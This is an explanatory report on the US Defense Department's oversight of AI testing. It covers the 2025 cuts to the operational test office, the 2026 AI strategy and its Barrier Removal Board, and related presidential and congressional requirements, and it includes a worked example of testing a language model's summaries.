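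The agency and DOT&E analyze the data separately. The agency reports to the head of its service, the program manager and DOT&E. The action officer drafts DOT&E's assessment, which goes out under the director's name. The agency and DOT&E can reach different conclusions from the same flights. For example, the agency might emphasize that crews found 30 percent more trucks overall, while DOT&E points out that nearly all the gain came from the desert.

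The director would then report that the test was adequate and that the detector is effective over open country but not over towns. The official responsible for the program could delay production, limit the detector to open country, or buy it for all uses despite the report. In that last case, the committees would know from the report that DoD had been warned.

### What falls outside the director's reach

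Congress forbids DoD to give the director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond offering advice. The director can use the results of that testing but cannot order a contractor to fix a fault they reveal.

For programs that are not on the list, the service's test agency plans the operational test and decides how many units it needs. The director has the right to the results and can send observers, but the test does not need the director's approval. Many AI tools probably fall into this group because they are cheap, unless someone at DOT&E notices them and argues for adding them to the list.

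Software bought as a service is another weak point. The instruction requires operational testing only if the service will affect how well troops can fight, so a chatbot that headquarters staff use to draft memos might get no operational test. When testing is required, the strategy focuses mainly on whether the service can survive a cyberattack and exchange data with other systems. If a unit subscribes to a commercial vehicle detector that runs on the vendor's computers, testers might try to break into the connection without measuring how many trucks the model misses.

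The rule about full-rate production also fits software badly. A factory moves from small batches to large ones, but a program office can copy a finished model to a thousand drones in an afternoon. The instruction therefore requires an initial operational test to support decisions to field software, but this requirement is only DoD policy. Software programs are supposed to deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and operational testers take part in the developers' regular testing only "as resources allow".

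Faster purchasing routes also change when testing happens. DoD aims to field equipment that troops need urgently in under two years, and part of the evaluation can follow deployment. Middle-tier programs hold an "operational demonstration". If the product is going straight into service, testers have to plan the demonstration like a full initial operational test. If it is moving to another purchasing route, the demonstration can be more limited, and the main test comes later.

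### What the office has published about AI

The director reports to Congress on testing across the department mainly through an annual report. The law requires the report by January 31, but the one for fiscal 2025 is dated March 2026. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, signed it.

In the report's introduction, Quade treats AI largely as a problem of testing capacity, saying that DoD needs sustained investment in test ranges and equipment that can imitate opponents' AI-enabled weapons. Without these, a system may pass its test against a weaker enemy than it will face. DOT&E also asks the department to recruit, train and keep testers with AI skills. The National Academies committee heard a similar complaint from the Air Force in 2023, so the shortage of such testers seems to have lasted.

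Quade also concludes that extensive use of AI makes it more important to study how operators cope with their systems. These judgments concern the department as a whole and do not show whether any particular AI product works.

The report proposes to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This would suit AI, for the reasons the National Academies committee gave. But the contractor has an interest in the outcome, and its test conditions may be easier than combat. The instruction already requires testers to decide whether earlier data are good enough before using them in an operational evaluation. That check would become more important if contractor data replaced some of the test flights by ordinary crews.

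The office does some AI work outside individual programs. HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a summary of budget documents, describes efforts to assess AI for cybersecurity as combatant commands begin to use it. The program behind these efforts also buys tools that let testers imitate an advanced attacker during exercises. Its results go to Congress and DoD's leaders.

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which has made the office's work harder for the public to follow. POGO, a watchdog group that tracks military spending, believes the removal violates federal law and has posted copies of the reports and the oversight lists. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to the Secretary to demand an explanation.

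Section 139 requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of each annual report with no restrictions on sharing, but it does not mention a website. The committees therefore keep their access, and the removal mostly affects people outside them, such as an engineer at a small contractor who wants to know why earlier systems failed their tests.

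## The May 2025 order that halved the operational test office

The operational test director has strong legal powers over major programs but needs staff to read the test plans and analyze the results. On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to lay off most of its civilian employees.

### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth gave his reasons in a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that a "comprehensive internal review" had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He did not list these functions or name the reviewers. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), DoD later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump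 administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the review.

Hegseth gave five orders:

- The office had to drop any function that was redundant or that no statute required.
- It would keep 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel. The other civilians would get layoff notices within seven days and go on leave. Those employed by the military services would return to their services, which could decide whether to keep the posts.
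- All the office's senior executives would go on leave immediately, and it could have no more than one in future.
- Contractors would stop supporting the office within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary.
- Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, would take over as acting head.

Hegseth estimated that all this would save more than $300 million a year.

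### What each staffing figure counts

A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the order, 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. Cutting the staff to 45 would make it 52 percent smaller, which is why many reports said that Hegseth had halved the office. Only civilian positions were cut, and the military staff could grow by three.

Hegseth wrote of 30 civilian positions "with no more than one" senior executive, which more naturally means that the executive is one of the 30. With the 15 military personnel, that makes 45. Military Times listed the senior leader separately, which would make 46, but the cut is about half either way.

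Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, has repeatedly said that the office lost about 74 percent of its staff. Her figure probably covers only civilians. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* put the civilian workforce at 118 before the order, and a cut from 118 to 30 is just under 75 percent. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganization, used a baseline of 126 authorized civilian positions. Breaking Defense reported that only 106 of those were filled.

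| What the figure counts | Before | Planned | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff (defense official) | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilian staff (defense official) | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Filled civilian positions (GAO) | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian workforce (CBS News) | 118 | 30 | 75% |
| Authorized civilian positions (GAO) | 126 | 30 | 76% |

It is unclear why the defense official counted 24 fewer civilians than GAO. The official may have left out employees on loan from the military services, whom the memo treats separately. GAO used the office's own staffing data and checked that they were reliable enough, so its count probably better reflects how much capacity the office lost.

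The layoffs took longer than Hegseth had ordered. Military Times reported that the office sent six rounds of notices between June and October 2025. A temporary spending law then paused layoffs across the government. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorized civilian positions, 50 percent above Hegseth's limit but 64 percent below the original 126.

The recovery was uneven. According to GAO, the cyber assessment program was back to nine positions, one fewer than before the order, while the land warfare group had five of its original 19. The air warfare group, which would presumably oversee a drone with a vehicle detector, had six of its original 14.

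### The budget and the lost contractors

The office cost roughly $377 million in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News. Saving $300 million would leave about $77 million, a cut of almost 80 percent, which is the figure Warren uses.

Most of the $300 million saving would have to come from contracts and other spending rather than salaries, because it amounts to more than $3 million for each of the 96 authorized positions the office was to lose. Hegseth did not say how the department had arrived at the estimate, or why it needed exactly 30 civilians, as a former senior defense official pointed out to DefenseScoop. Warren was still asking for the analysis in August 2026.

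The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center, did much of the contract work. It gave the office technical expertise and managed DoD's raw test data. IDA's president, retired General Norton Schwartz, told employees that DoD was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the test office and that IDA could not keep all its staff.

The action officers then had trouble accessing test data for about two months, just as they were taking over programs from colleagues who had left. An action officer reviewing a new version of the vehicle detector, for example, might have been unable to compare its results with those from the previous version's test flights. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

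### The programs that left the oversight list

The office also shortened the list of programs it oversees. On August 5, 2025, Quade sent Warren a list of 251 programs. Two days later, the office posted a new list, dated July 31, that omitted 94 of them. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, suspected that Quade's answer was "purposely inaccurate", according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). Someone may also have simply attached an old list.

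Other counts of the removals differ slightly. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports a drop of 99 programs, from 251 to 152, because it counts only programs whose operational testing the office oversees. Five of the 99 probably stayed on the list for another kind of testing, such as live-fire tests. GAO's totals, 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, may be higher because they include secret programs that the public list leaves out.

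The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to supplement or replace some Black Hawk helicopters, was one of the programs that lost oversight of its operational testing. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Warren and Norcross objected that the Army was trying to speed up the program before testing was complete. If the aircraft legally counts as a major program, the Army still needs the director's approval for its operational test plan, whether or not it is on the oversight list.

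The letter also named several missile-warning and satellite programs that could become part of Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile shield. Within days of the order, Defense News had reported that the main motive for the cuts was concern about the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome. If that is true, the office was cut because it acted independently. Quade told Warren that the office would work with "relevant stakeholders" to decide how closely to oversee the shield. The department declined to comment on the letter.

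Not every removal meant a loss of oversight. Some programs had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and in some cases the office decided it no longer needed to watch them. Only the last group clearly involves a choice to reduce oversight. POGO also objected to the removal of the Army's new rifle, but Soldier Systems reports that the office still covered it in the annual report released in March 2026.

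The remaining staff had more to do even though the list was shorter. There were about two programs for each authorized civilian position before the order and nearly four in January 2026. This is a crude measure, since some positions are administrative and some programs take far more work than others. But it fits the accounts of action officers, who told GAO they had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both.

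In February 2026 the list also included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs. Action officers worried that the services could use the middle tier, a faster purchasing route, to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Many AI projects could probably avoid these tests the same way, since fast purchasing suits software that changes every few months.

Outsiders can no longer easily check which programs are on the list. Opening DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), a web page dated July 2, now requires a DoD identity card.

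### What happened to the AI specialists

The reorganization abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, where the office's AI specialists worked. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024), a report the directorate sponsored, names three of its leaders: Paul Lowe, the acting head; Jeremy Werner, the chief scientist; and Nilo Thomas, the adviser on software and AI. Seven research organizations were developing test methods for them.

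The directorate probably drafted the AI testing manual that director Douglas Schmidt approved three months later, since developing policy was part of its job. The directorate's people have since scattered:

- Sandra Hobson, its previous head, moved to a DoD post in special operations policy, according to NDIA's *Dr. Sandra Hobson*. Lowe was already acting head by September 2024, so Hobson evidently left before the cuts.
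- Werner had come to the office as an action officer for naval warfare and became chief scientist in December 2021, according to SOF Week's *Mr. Jeremy S. Werner, PhD, ST*. By 2026 he worked for Cadence Design Systems, a company that makes software for designing chips. ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum* lists him as a speaker on using AI and detailed simulations to test systems earlier. It is unclear whether the cuts were the reason he left.
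- It is also unclear where Lowe and Thomas went.

Schmidt had left by January 2025, when Raymond O'Toole became acting director, and Quade replaced O'Toole in May. The Senate confirmed Amy Henninger as permanent director that December, as Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms Coast Guard's new top admiral, other key DoD officials* (2025) reported. She had told senators in written answers that she had "focused expertise in advanced technology" and experience bringing new technologies into testing. Quade became a senior advisor at Roosevelt DC. His profile there, *Rick Quade*, credits him with "streamlining manpower" and "reinforcing statutory rigor" at the test office.

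Henninger's background gives the office some technical knowledge at the top, and the reorganization also created a technical director post. But DOT&E's *Leadership* page lists deputies only for air, naval, land, space and cyber matters, not for AI or policy. An action officer for aircraft may know a lot about AI but still has a full list of aircraft to follow. The planned overhaul of the office's test manuals is now harder because the team most likely to have written the AI manual no longer exists.

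DoD still has AI testers elsewhere, including in the CDAO, under its director of test and evaluation, Robert Houston. However, the CDAO also supplies AI to the rest of the department and lacks the legal independence of the operational test director.

### Duplication or a second opinion

The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, defended the cuts, saying that the order "eliminates redundancy in the defense acquisition system" and would show greater trust in the services and combatant commands. Hegseth acknowledged a tradeoff in November 2025, when he said of a wider overhaul of weapons buying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would accept more failed purchases if troops got useful equipment sooner.

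The argument about duplication has some merit, because the services run the tests and write their own evaluations. A former senior official told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*) that the cuts were therefore unlikely to make equipment less safe. The official would have been more worried if the order had changed testing standards, which it did not.

The case for the second assessment is that a service may not want to hear that a weapon it has championed does not work. Suppose an Air Force test team reports that the vehicle detector helped crews find 30 percent more trucks. An action officer with time to review the flights would see that the detector failed over towns, but an overworked one might accept the summary, and the commander would then not know when to distrust the detector. GAO described this danger as "undocumented shortfalls", and the action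 officers it interviewed thought that the loss of staff had made it more likely. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

Two later developments weaken the former official's reassurance. In March 2026 the office announced that it would overhaul its test policies, so standards may change. Warren and Norcross wrote that the services were reducing their own testing capabilities. If so, the office has fewer staff to check the services' testing while that testing becomes less thorough.

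Another former senior official had the opposite concern, telling DefenseScoop that the cuts could slow programs down, including those for AI and autonomous systems. Major programs still need the director to approve their test plans, and approval might take longer with fewer people to review them. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

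The office lost standing as well as staff. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to a two-star general, and the reorganization gave their duties to lower-grade action officers on top of their existing work. A general is probably more likely to listen to an action officer who says a test plan is inadequate if that officer's boss is equal in rank to the general. Henninger was trying to turn these roles into proper supervisory posts, though still below the executive grade.

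### Was the order lawful, and what did Congress do?

In June 2025 Warren argued that the cuts could violate the law. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Warren Slams Hegseth Plans to Cut Pentagon Testing Office* (2025), she wrote that Congress had legislated several times to protect the office's independence so that the services could not mislead it. The law requires the director to oversee every major program and report to Congress each year. If 30 civilians cannot do that, the Secretary's cuts have left the office unable to comply.

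Robert Behler, who led the office in Trump's first term, doubted that so few people could do everything the law required. He mentioned the annual report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, also had questions about the cuts, which he said "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy."

Hegseth had anticipated the objection, keeping what he called the office's "core statutory function" and telling Quade to make sure that it complied with the law. No provision set a minimum number of staff, so Warren's case depends on showing that the office failed to do something the law required. There is little evidence that it did. The office produced its annual report for 2025 about six weeks after the legal deadline, but the cuts may not have caused the delay.

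Congress responded in three ways. A Senate report on the fiscal 2026 defense act called for the GAO review, which GAO published on June 30, 2026. Section 904 of the act contains the December 2025 provisions on adequate funding and research centers. Permission to hire research centers partly makes up for the order to end contractor support, and Norcross had sponsored a House amendment with a similar aim. A statement accompanying that year's spending law required the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026.

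On August 12, 2026, Warren and Norcross wrote to Hegseth again, citing GAO's findings. They argued that DoD was not meeting the requirements of section 904 and urged him to reverse the cuts. They also asked 26 questions, including whether the office had removed more programs since the list fell to 173.

Section 904 is weaker than it looks, because the Secretary prepares the budget request and can decide that a small office is sufficient. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that lawmakers consider whether the director has enough authority over staffing and whether the deputies should be senior executives again. It also raised the possibility of explicitly requiring the office to oversee middle-tier programs, which would give it a legal reason to ask for more people.

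### How secure the jobs were

Only Congress could have abolished the director's post or transferred its powers, but the director's staff had no such protection. Hegseth used a memo to put every senior executive in the office on leave and ordered the office to cut its civilian positions by three quarters.

How quickly people lost their work depended partly on who employed them. Civil servants had legal rights in the layoff process, and employees on loan from a service had a chance of keeping their posts when they returned to it. Contractors had the least protection, because the department could end their work within a week.

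The kind of work also affected which posts were cut and how quickly they returned. Section 139 of the U.S. Code makes the director responsible for operational test policy but does not require a separate unit to write it, so Hegseth's order could eliminate the AI policy team without removing the duty. Cyber and space posts came back faster than most others, although the law sets no minimum size for either group. This suggests the priorities of DoD's current leaders mattered at least as much as the statute. An AI tester considering a job in the office would benefit from asking which of the director's legal duties the post supports and whether any of those leaders back the work.

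In June 2026 the office was still analyzing its workforce and workload in response to an inquiry from Congress, so the total of 45 civilian positions may change again.

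## The Barrier Removal Board and the requirements it can waive

The 2025 cuts removed many of the people who applied DoD's rules for testing AI but left most of the rules in place. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a six-page AI strategy that created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. He also listed test and evaluation among the areas where he wanted DoD to eliminate "blockers".

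### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth issued three memos that day to set an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert to contractors. In the strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), he described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and ordered seven priority projects to set the pace for the rest of the department. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Ender's Foundry, improves simulations. That could also help testers, because automated searches for a model's worst failures need a simulation to run in.

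The CDAO has to measure how quickly these projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and how it affects the mission. Hegseth wrote that future funding would depend mainly on use and mission impact. He did not ask for error rates. A tester could argue that a misidentified target is a mission impact, but unnoticed mistakes are much harder to count than users.

Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that DoD could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that deadline became a primary criterion for buying models. Installation, security checks and any tests have to fit within the 30 days, though Hegseth did not order DoD to field every new model or to skip testing.

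He also wanted to eliminate blockers in data sharing, contracting, hiring, and authorizations to operate on DoD networks. He told officials to approach tradeoffs between risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth described the board in one sentence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was to set it up, and it could waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other blockers "for immediate resolution". Hegseth did not specify who would sit on the board, whether a tester could argue against a waiver, or whether the board had to give its reasons in writing. DoD's manual on cyber qualifications, by contrast, requires a recorded justification for each waiver.

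Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He said DoD would now treat barriers, including those in testing, as "operational risks". The board belongs to Michael's office and can take a problem to the deputy secretary. Michael also oversees the CDAO and the office that writes guidance on developmental testing. A tester who objects to a waiver may therefore have to appeal to the official whose board granted it.

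One line in the strategy has worried people outside DoD: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI safety, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, but in a bureaucracy it can mean that everyone agrees on a plan. Hegseth did not define the word, and the passage is mainly about the pace of work, so he may have meant either.

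### Responsible AI without the vendor's limits

Since 2021, Responsible AI had meant putting DoD's five ethical principles into practice. Hegseth "clarified" the term under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He wanted models free from ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The CDAO had until April 9 to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". The under secretary for acquisition had until July 8 to start putting "any lawful use" language into every DoD contract for AI services.

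Hegseth did not withdraw the 2020 principles, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the way DoD implements them. But he told the CDAO to align its existing AI guidance with the strategy, and in the speech he said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". The equitable principle is therefore formally in place but out of favor. Testers can still check whether the vehicle detector makes more mistakes in some regions than in others, but they would be wise to call this a reliability test.

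A usage policy lists what a company's customers may not do with its model. The AI company Anthropic insisted on being able to limit the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. DoD responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Kane and Chaudhry see problems with letting private companies make such decisions, but they think DoD's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge of how to use the technology.

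Under an "any lawful use" contract, a company can no longer refuse a lawful use because it considers its model too unreliable for the job. Government lawyers decide whether the use is lawful, and government testers have to find out whether the model is good enough. For example, it may be lawful to have a language model translate intercepted messages in a dialect it handles badly. If no tester checks the translations, an analyst may act on a wrong one before anyone discovers the problem.

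The change removes less verification than it might seem to, because a usage policy prohibits certain purposes but doesn't show how often the model fails at the others. A company also usually cannot see what DoD does on a classified network. Still, a company knows its own model well, and its refusal could at least make DoD stop and look for evidence.

The demand for objectivity might even help testers if the CDAO defines it as factual accuracy, because they could then use it to require tests for invented answers. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which advanced models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but a range that wide is a good reason to test each model before relying on it. If the CDAO defines objectivity only as the absence of political slant, a model could pass even if it makes up facts such as the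 location of a bridge.

### What the board can and cannot waive

Hegseth himself faced a statutory limit that same week when he moved several innovation offices under Michael. The law requires the Defense Innovation Unit to report directly to the Secretary, and Hegseth acknowledged that he could not change this, Breaking Defense reported.

The same distinction determines what the board can do to the requirements that testers and responsible AI staff rely on. The strategy has no list of these, so the last column of this table is a reading of the board's one-sentence mandate:

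| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The operational test director approves a major program's test plan and reports before full-rate production | Title 10 of the U.S. Code | No |
| DoD assesses its major AI systems under a standard framework | Fiscal 2026 defense act | No |
| AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | Probably not, since the Secretary cannot overrule the President |
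| Software gets a security authorization before it runs on a DoD network | Statute requires security, and DoD sets much of the procedure | Only DoD's part of the procedure |
| Software outside major programs gets an operational test before fielding | DoD Instruction 5000.98 | Yes |
| Testers keep a set of data that the developer never sees | DoD Manual 5000.101 | Yes |
| Projects follow the five ethical principles | Secretary's memo of 2020 | Yes |
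| Teams complete the Responsible AI Toolkit | Voluntary guidance | There is nothing to waive |

Most AI-specific rules are in the lower half of the table. The statutes on operational testing are older and cover weapons in general, so they apply to an AI product mainly when it is part of a major program. The directive on autonomous weapons is also DoD policy, but it has its own waiver procedure.

Congress sometimes allows waivers of a statute, and it usually names who can grant them. For example, it banned DoD from using AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but let the Secretary make exceptions for purposes such as research and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Hegseth's strategy does not delegate such powers to the board.

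The board can apparently waive the AI testing manual because it is DoD policy, but doing so could cause a dispute. The operational test director is responsible by law for operational test policy and does not answer to Michael, so a director could argue that Michael's board has no right to waive the director's manual. Michael could answer that the board acts for the Secretary, whom the director also works for. The current Secretary, who created the board, would probably settle the matter.

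### A request for six more weeks

In a hypothetical case, a combatant command wants to use a language model released 20 days ago to summarize intelligence reports. In early trials, the tester found that the model summarizes single reports well but sometimes invents a detail when two reports contradict each other.

The tester wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of summaries contain an invented detail. As in the vehicle test, the calculation is 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives 59 summaries without an error. The command uses five kinds of report and needs 59 summaries for each, or 295 in total. Two analysts must each check every summary against the original reports, at 40 minutes per summary. That takes each analyst about 197 hours, or a little under six weeks at 35 hours a week.

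The tester therefore asks for six more weeks, which would delay the model until day 62. The program manager wants it in use by day 30. What happens next depends on the rule behind the request:

- **Voluntary guidance.** If the tester can point only to the toolkit or a guidebook, the manager can refuse without going to the board.
- **A DoD instruction or manual.** The manager has to complete the test or get a waiver. The AI testing manual excludes generative AI, so the tester would have to rely on the more general instruction and argue that bad intelligence affects how well troops can fight.
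- **A statute.** If the model is part of a major program's operational test, the board cannot waive the director's approval of the plan. It can still ask the deputy secretary to put pressure on everyone involved. The statute requires adequate testing but does not mention six weeks, so the director has to defend that figure.

The first two are much more likely for a language model that a command buys by subscription. If the case does reach the board, the tester will have to persuade people whose job is to remove barriers and who have orders to judge risks as if at war. A general appeal to caution will probably fail, so the tester would do better to show them a detail the model invented during the trials and explain what a commander might have done with it.

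The manager also has a reasonable argument. If the company replaces the model every three months, six weeks is about half of a version's useful life. Meanwhile, analysts have to read everything themselves, and tired analysts also make mistakes.

The manager and the tester might agree on a limited release. On day 30, the command could start using the model for single reports, which it handled well, but not for contradictory ones until the tests are finished. This would meet the manager's deadline and give the tester the six weeks. The tester should insist on a written limit with a named official responsible for it, because people who like the tool will want to use it beyond that limit.

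A waiver may not save much time. The board meets monthly, so a manager who has just missed a meeting could wait four weeks for the next one. If the analysts keep working, they will have finished more than two thirds of the test by then.

### What is known about actual waivers

Kane and Chaudhry write that DoD set up the board and over 18 months cleared non-statutory barriers "long overdue for removal". They do not identify any specific waiver, and DoD does not appear to have published a list. The board may have canceled important tests or spent its time eliminating duplicate paperwork.

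The Board's waivers can remove steps but cannot add reviewers, and one survey suggests that the Board had not solved the delays in security approvals. A single authorization to operate can take 12 to 18 months. Hegseth wanted DoD organizations to accept one another's authorizations quickly, and Congress has put such reciprocity into law. But in the survey, from mid-2026 and cited by Kane and Chaudhry, none of the department's decision makers reported getting authorizations in under six months. Some said that "reciprocity" still often meant repeating the whole review.

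Congress could ask for the board's records, and it already requires similar disclosure for autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires DoD to notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving the directive on those weapons, according to *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on the annual act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The notice must be unclassified and state the waiver's reason and duration. The January strategy has no such reporting rule for waivers of ordinary AI tests.

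### Delay as a risk

The department argues for speed because delay also does harm. If the vehicle detector would help crews find missile launchers, crews miss some of them during each month of testing. Opponents also keep improving their own AI. And when a security review takes a year but the company updates its model every few months, the delay protects no one, because the reviewers approve a version that nobody uses any more.

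*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), an article from George Washington University's law school, criticizes the strategy for treating oversight and speed as a zero-sum tradeoff and for turning governance from a baseline into a negotiable exception. It also finds that "any lawful use" contracts shift risk management from companies to the government, while contracting officers have no method for judging whether a model is "objective". Meanwhile, DoD is losing experienced acquisition staff to retirements, buyouts and layoffs, and the more waivers the board can grant, the more DoD depends on experienced people to judge which ones are safe.

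DoD leaders could waive the department's own rules before 2026, but a manager normally had to persuade the official responsible for the rule, who had a reason to defend it. Requests now go to a board that exists to remove barriers, and Hegseth told it in advance that being too slow is the greater danger. The article is right that this makes testing requirements easier to waive, but without a list of waivers, outsiders can't show that the board has waived any.

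Some critics of the strategy accept much of the argument for speed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants DoD to encourage its staff to take more industrial and operational risk and to discard failures quickly. But it recommends modernizing testing and oversight rather than eliminating them, and warns against "gutting" the department's capacity to test.

A security authorization covers whether software endangers the network. Kane and Chaudhry suggest letting officials grant it provisionally and monitor the software afterward. They would not relax, for anyone, the separate check of whether the model does what the company promised. This seems sensible for the language model. The command could install it quickly on a secure network, but would still have to wait for evidence before trusting its summaries of contradictory reports.

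### What NSPM-11 adds

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, makes assurance one of the four pillars of national security AI. Like Hegseth's strategy, it calls for rapid adoption, but it contains more that testers can use.

For example, it defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A tester who wants to try the vehicle detector over towns can cite this definition even if the contract mentions only desert roads. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. This resembles the governable principle, which also specifies that people can switch the system off.

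Trump also ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on changes should help testers. If a company could quietly update the language model, the tester's 295 summaries might reflect a version that no longer existed. But the ban on disabling systems would also prevent a company that discovers a dangerous fault from shutting the model down by itself.

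The memorandum set several deadlines:

- **By September 3,** the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems.
- **By the same date,** officials had to draw up a plan for computing resources, which was to include an AI test range if Congress provided the money.
- **By October 3,** DoD and the intelligence agencies had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. They also had to develop a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance.

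Two White House officials review the test methods before any publication, and some of the methods may be classified. DoD could therefore have met the October deadline without publishing any of them.

Trump required DoD to produce test methods through the director of the National Security Agency, but he did not put any one office in charge of assurance. The agency specializes in intelligence and communications security, and it knows a lot about attacks on software. It may know less about how a tired drone crew uses a vehicle detector, so it would need help from the operational testers.

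Nobody has the job of applying the methods across the department. Kane and Chaudhry consider two candidates, the Responsible AI Division and the operational test director's office, and conclude that both have lost too many people to do it. Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit AI specialists, which could help.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the assurance standard "precise" and notes that testing moves from a voluntary program at a civilian standards agency to the national security agencies. It also points out that the memorandum does not settle who decides what counts as "lawful". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's commitments to constitutional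 rights and civil liberties as "lip service".

A tester who wants six more weeks can cite the memorandum, but it offers only weak protection. The board probably cannot waive the President's demand for "rigorous" measures. But Trump did not specify how many trials that takes, so a manager could run a one-week test and call it rigorous. The published methods could prevent this if they included minimum standards. The 30-day aim comes from Hegseth's own strategy, so he could relax it without asking Trump, who called only for new models "without delay".

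### The evaluation bodies that Congress ordered

In the fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law in December 2025, Congress had already ordered DoD to create new bodies for AI. Kane and Chaudhry mention a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, without giving section numbers. The sandbox is clearly in section 1534 and the evaluation team in section 1533. The subcommittee is probably the AI Futures Steering Committee in section 1535, whose deadline had also passed.

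| Section | Body | Deadline to set it up | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Cross-functional team for AI model assessment | June 1, 2026 | A standard assessment framework by June 1, 2027 |
| 1534 | Task force on AI sandboxes | April 1, 2026 | A briefing to Congress by August 1, 2026 |
| 1535 | AI Futures Steering Committee | April 1, 2026 | A report to Congress by January 31, 2027 |

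The assessment team matters most to testers. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the team's framework to include performance standards, test procedures, documentation, and compliance with ethical principles. DoD then has to assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The board could not waive these assessments, so practices that now depend on manuals and voluntary guidance would gain some legal protection.

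The section has weaknesses, though. Congress set no minimum level of performance. The chief of the CDAO, which also supplies AI to the rest of the department, heads the team. The listed members include Michael's office and the officials who buy weapons for the services, but not the operational test director, whom the Secretary could add.

A system also counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 DoD users each year. If 200 analysts use the vehicle detector, DoD does not have to assess it, even if its alerts help crews choose targets. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. They also contrast the 2028 deadline with the pace of new models, which come out many times a year.

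The sandbox is a secure, isolated computing environment where people can try out AI without affecting real operations. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) lists testing among the sandbox's uses, but Congress wanted it mainly for experimentation and for helping staff get used to AI. It could give the tester a safe place to run the language model, but it would not supply the two analysts.

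The steering committee, which the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead, has a longer-term task. In its report, the committee must propose policies for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most kinds of thinking. It has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues fear that its busy members could delegate the work to people with less authority, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the hard questions.

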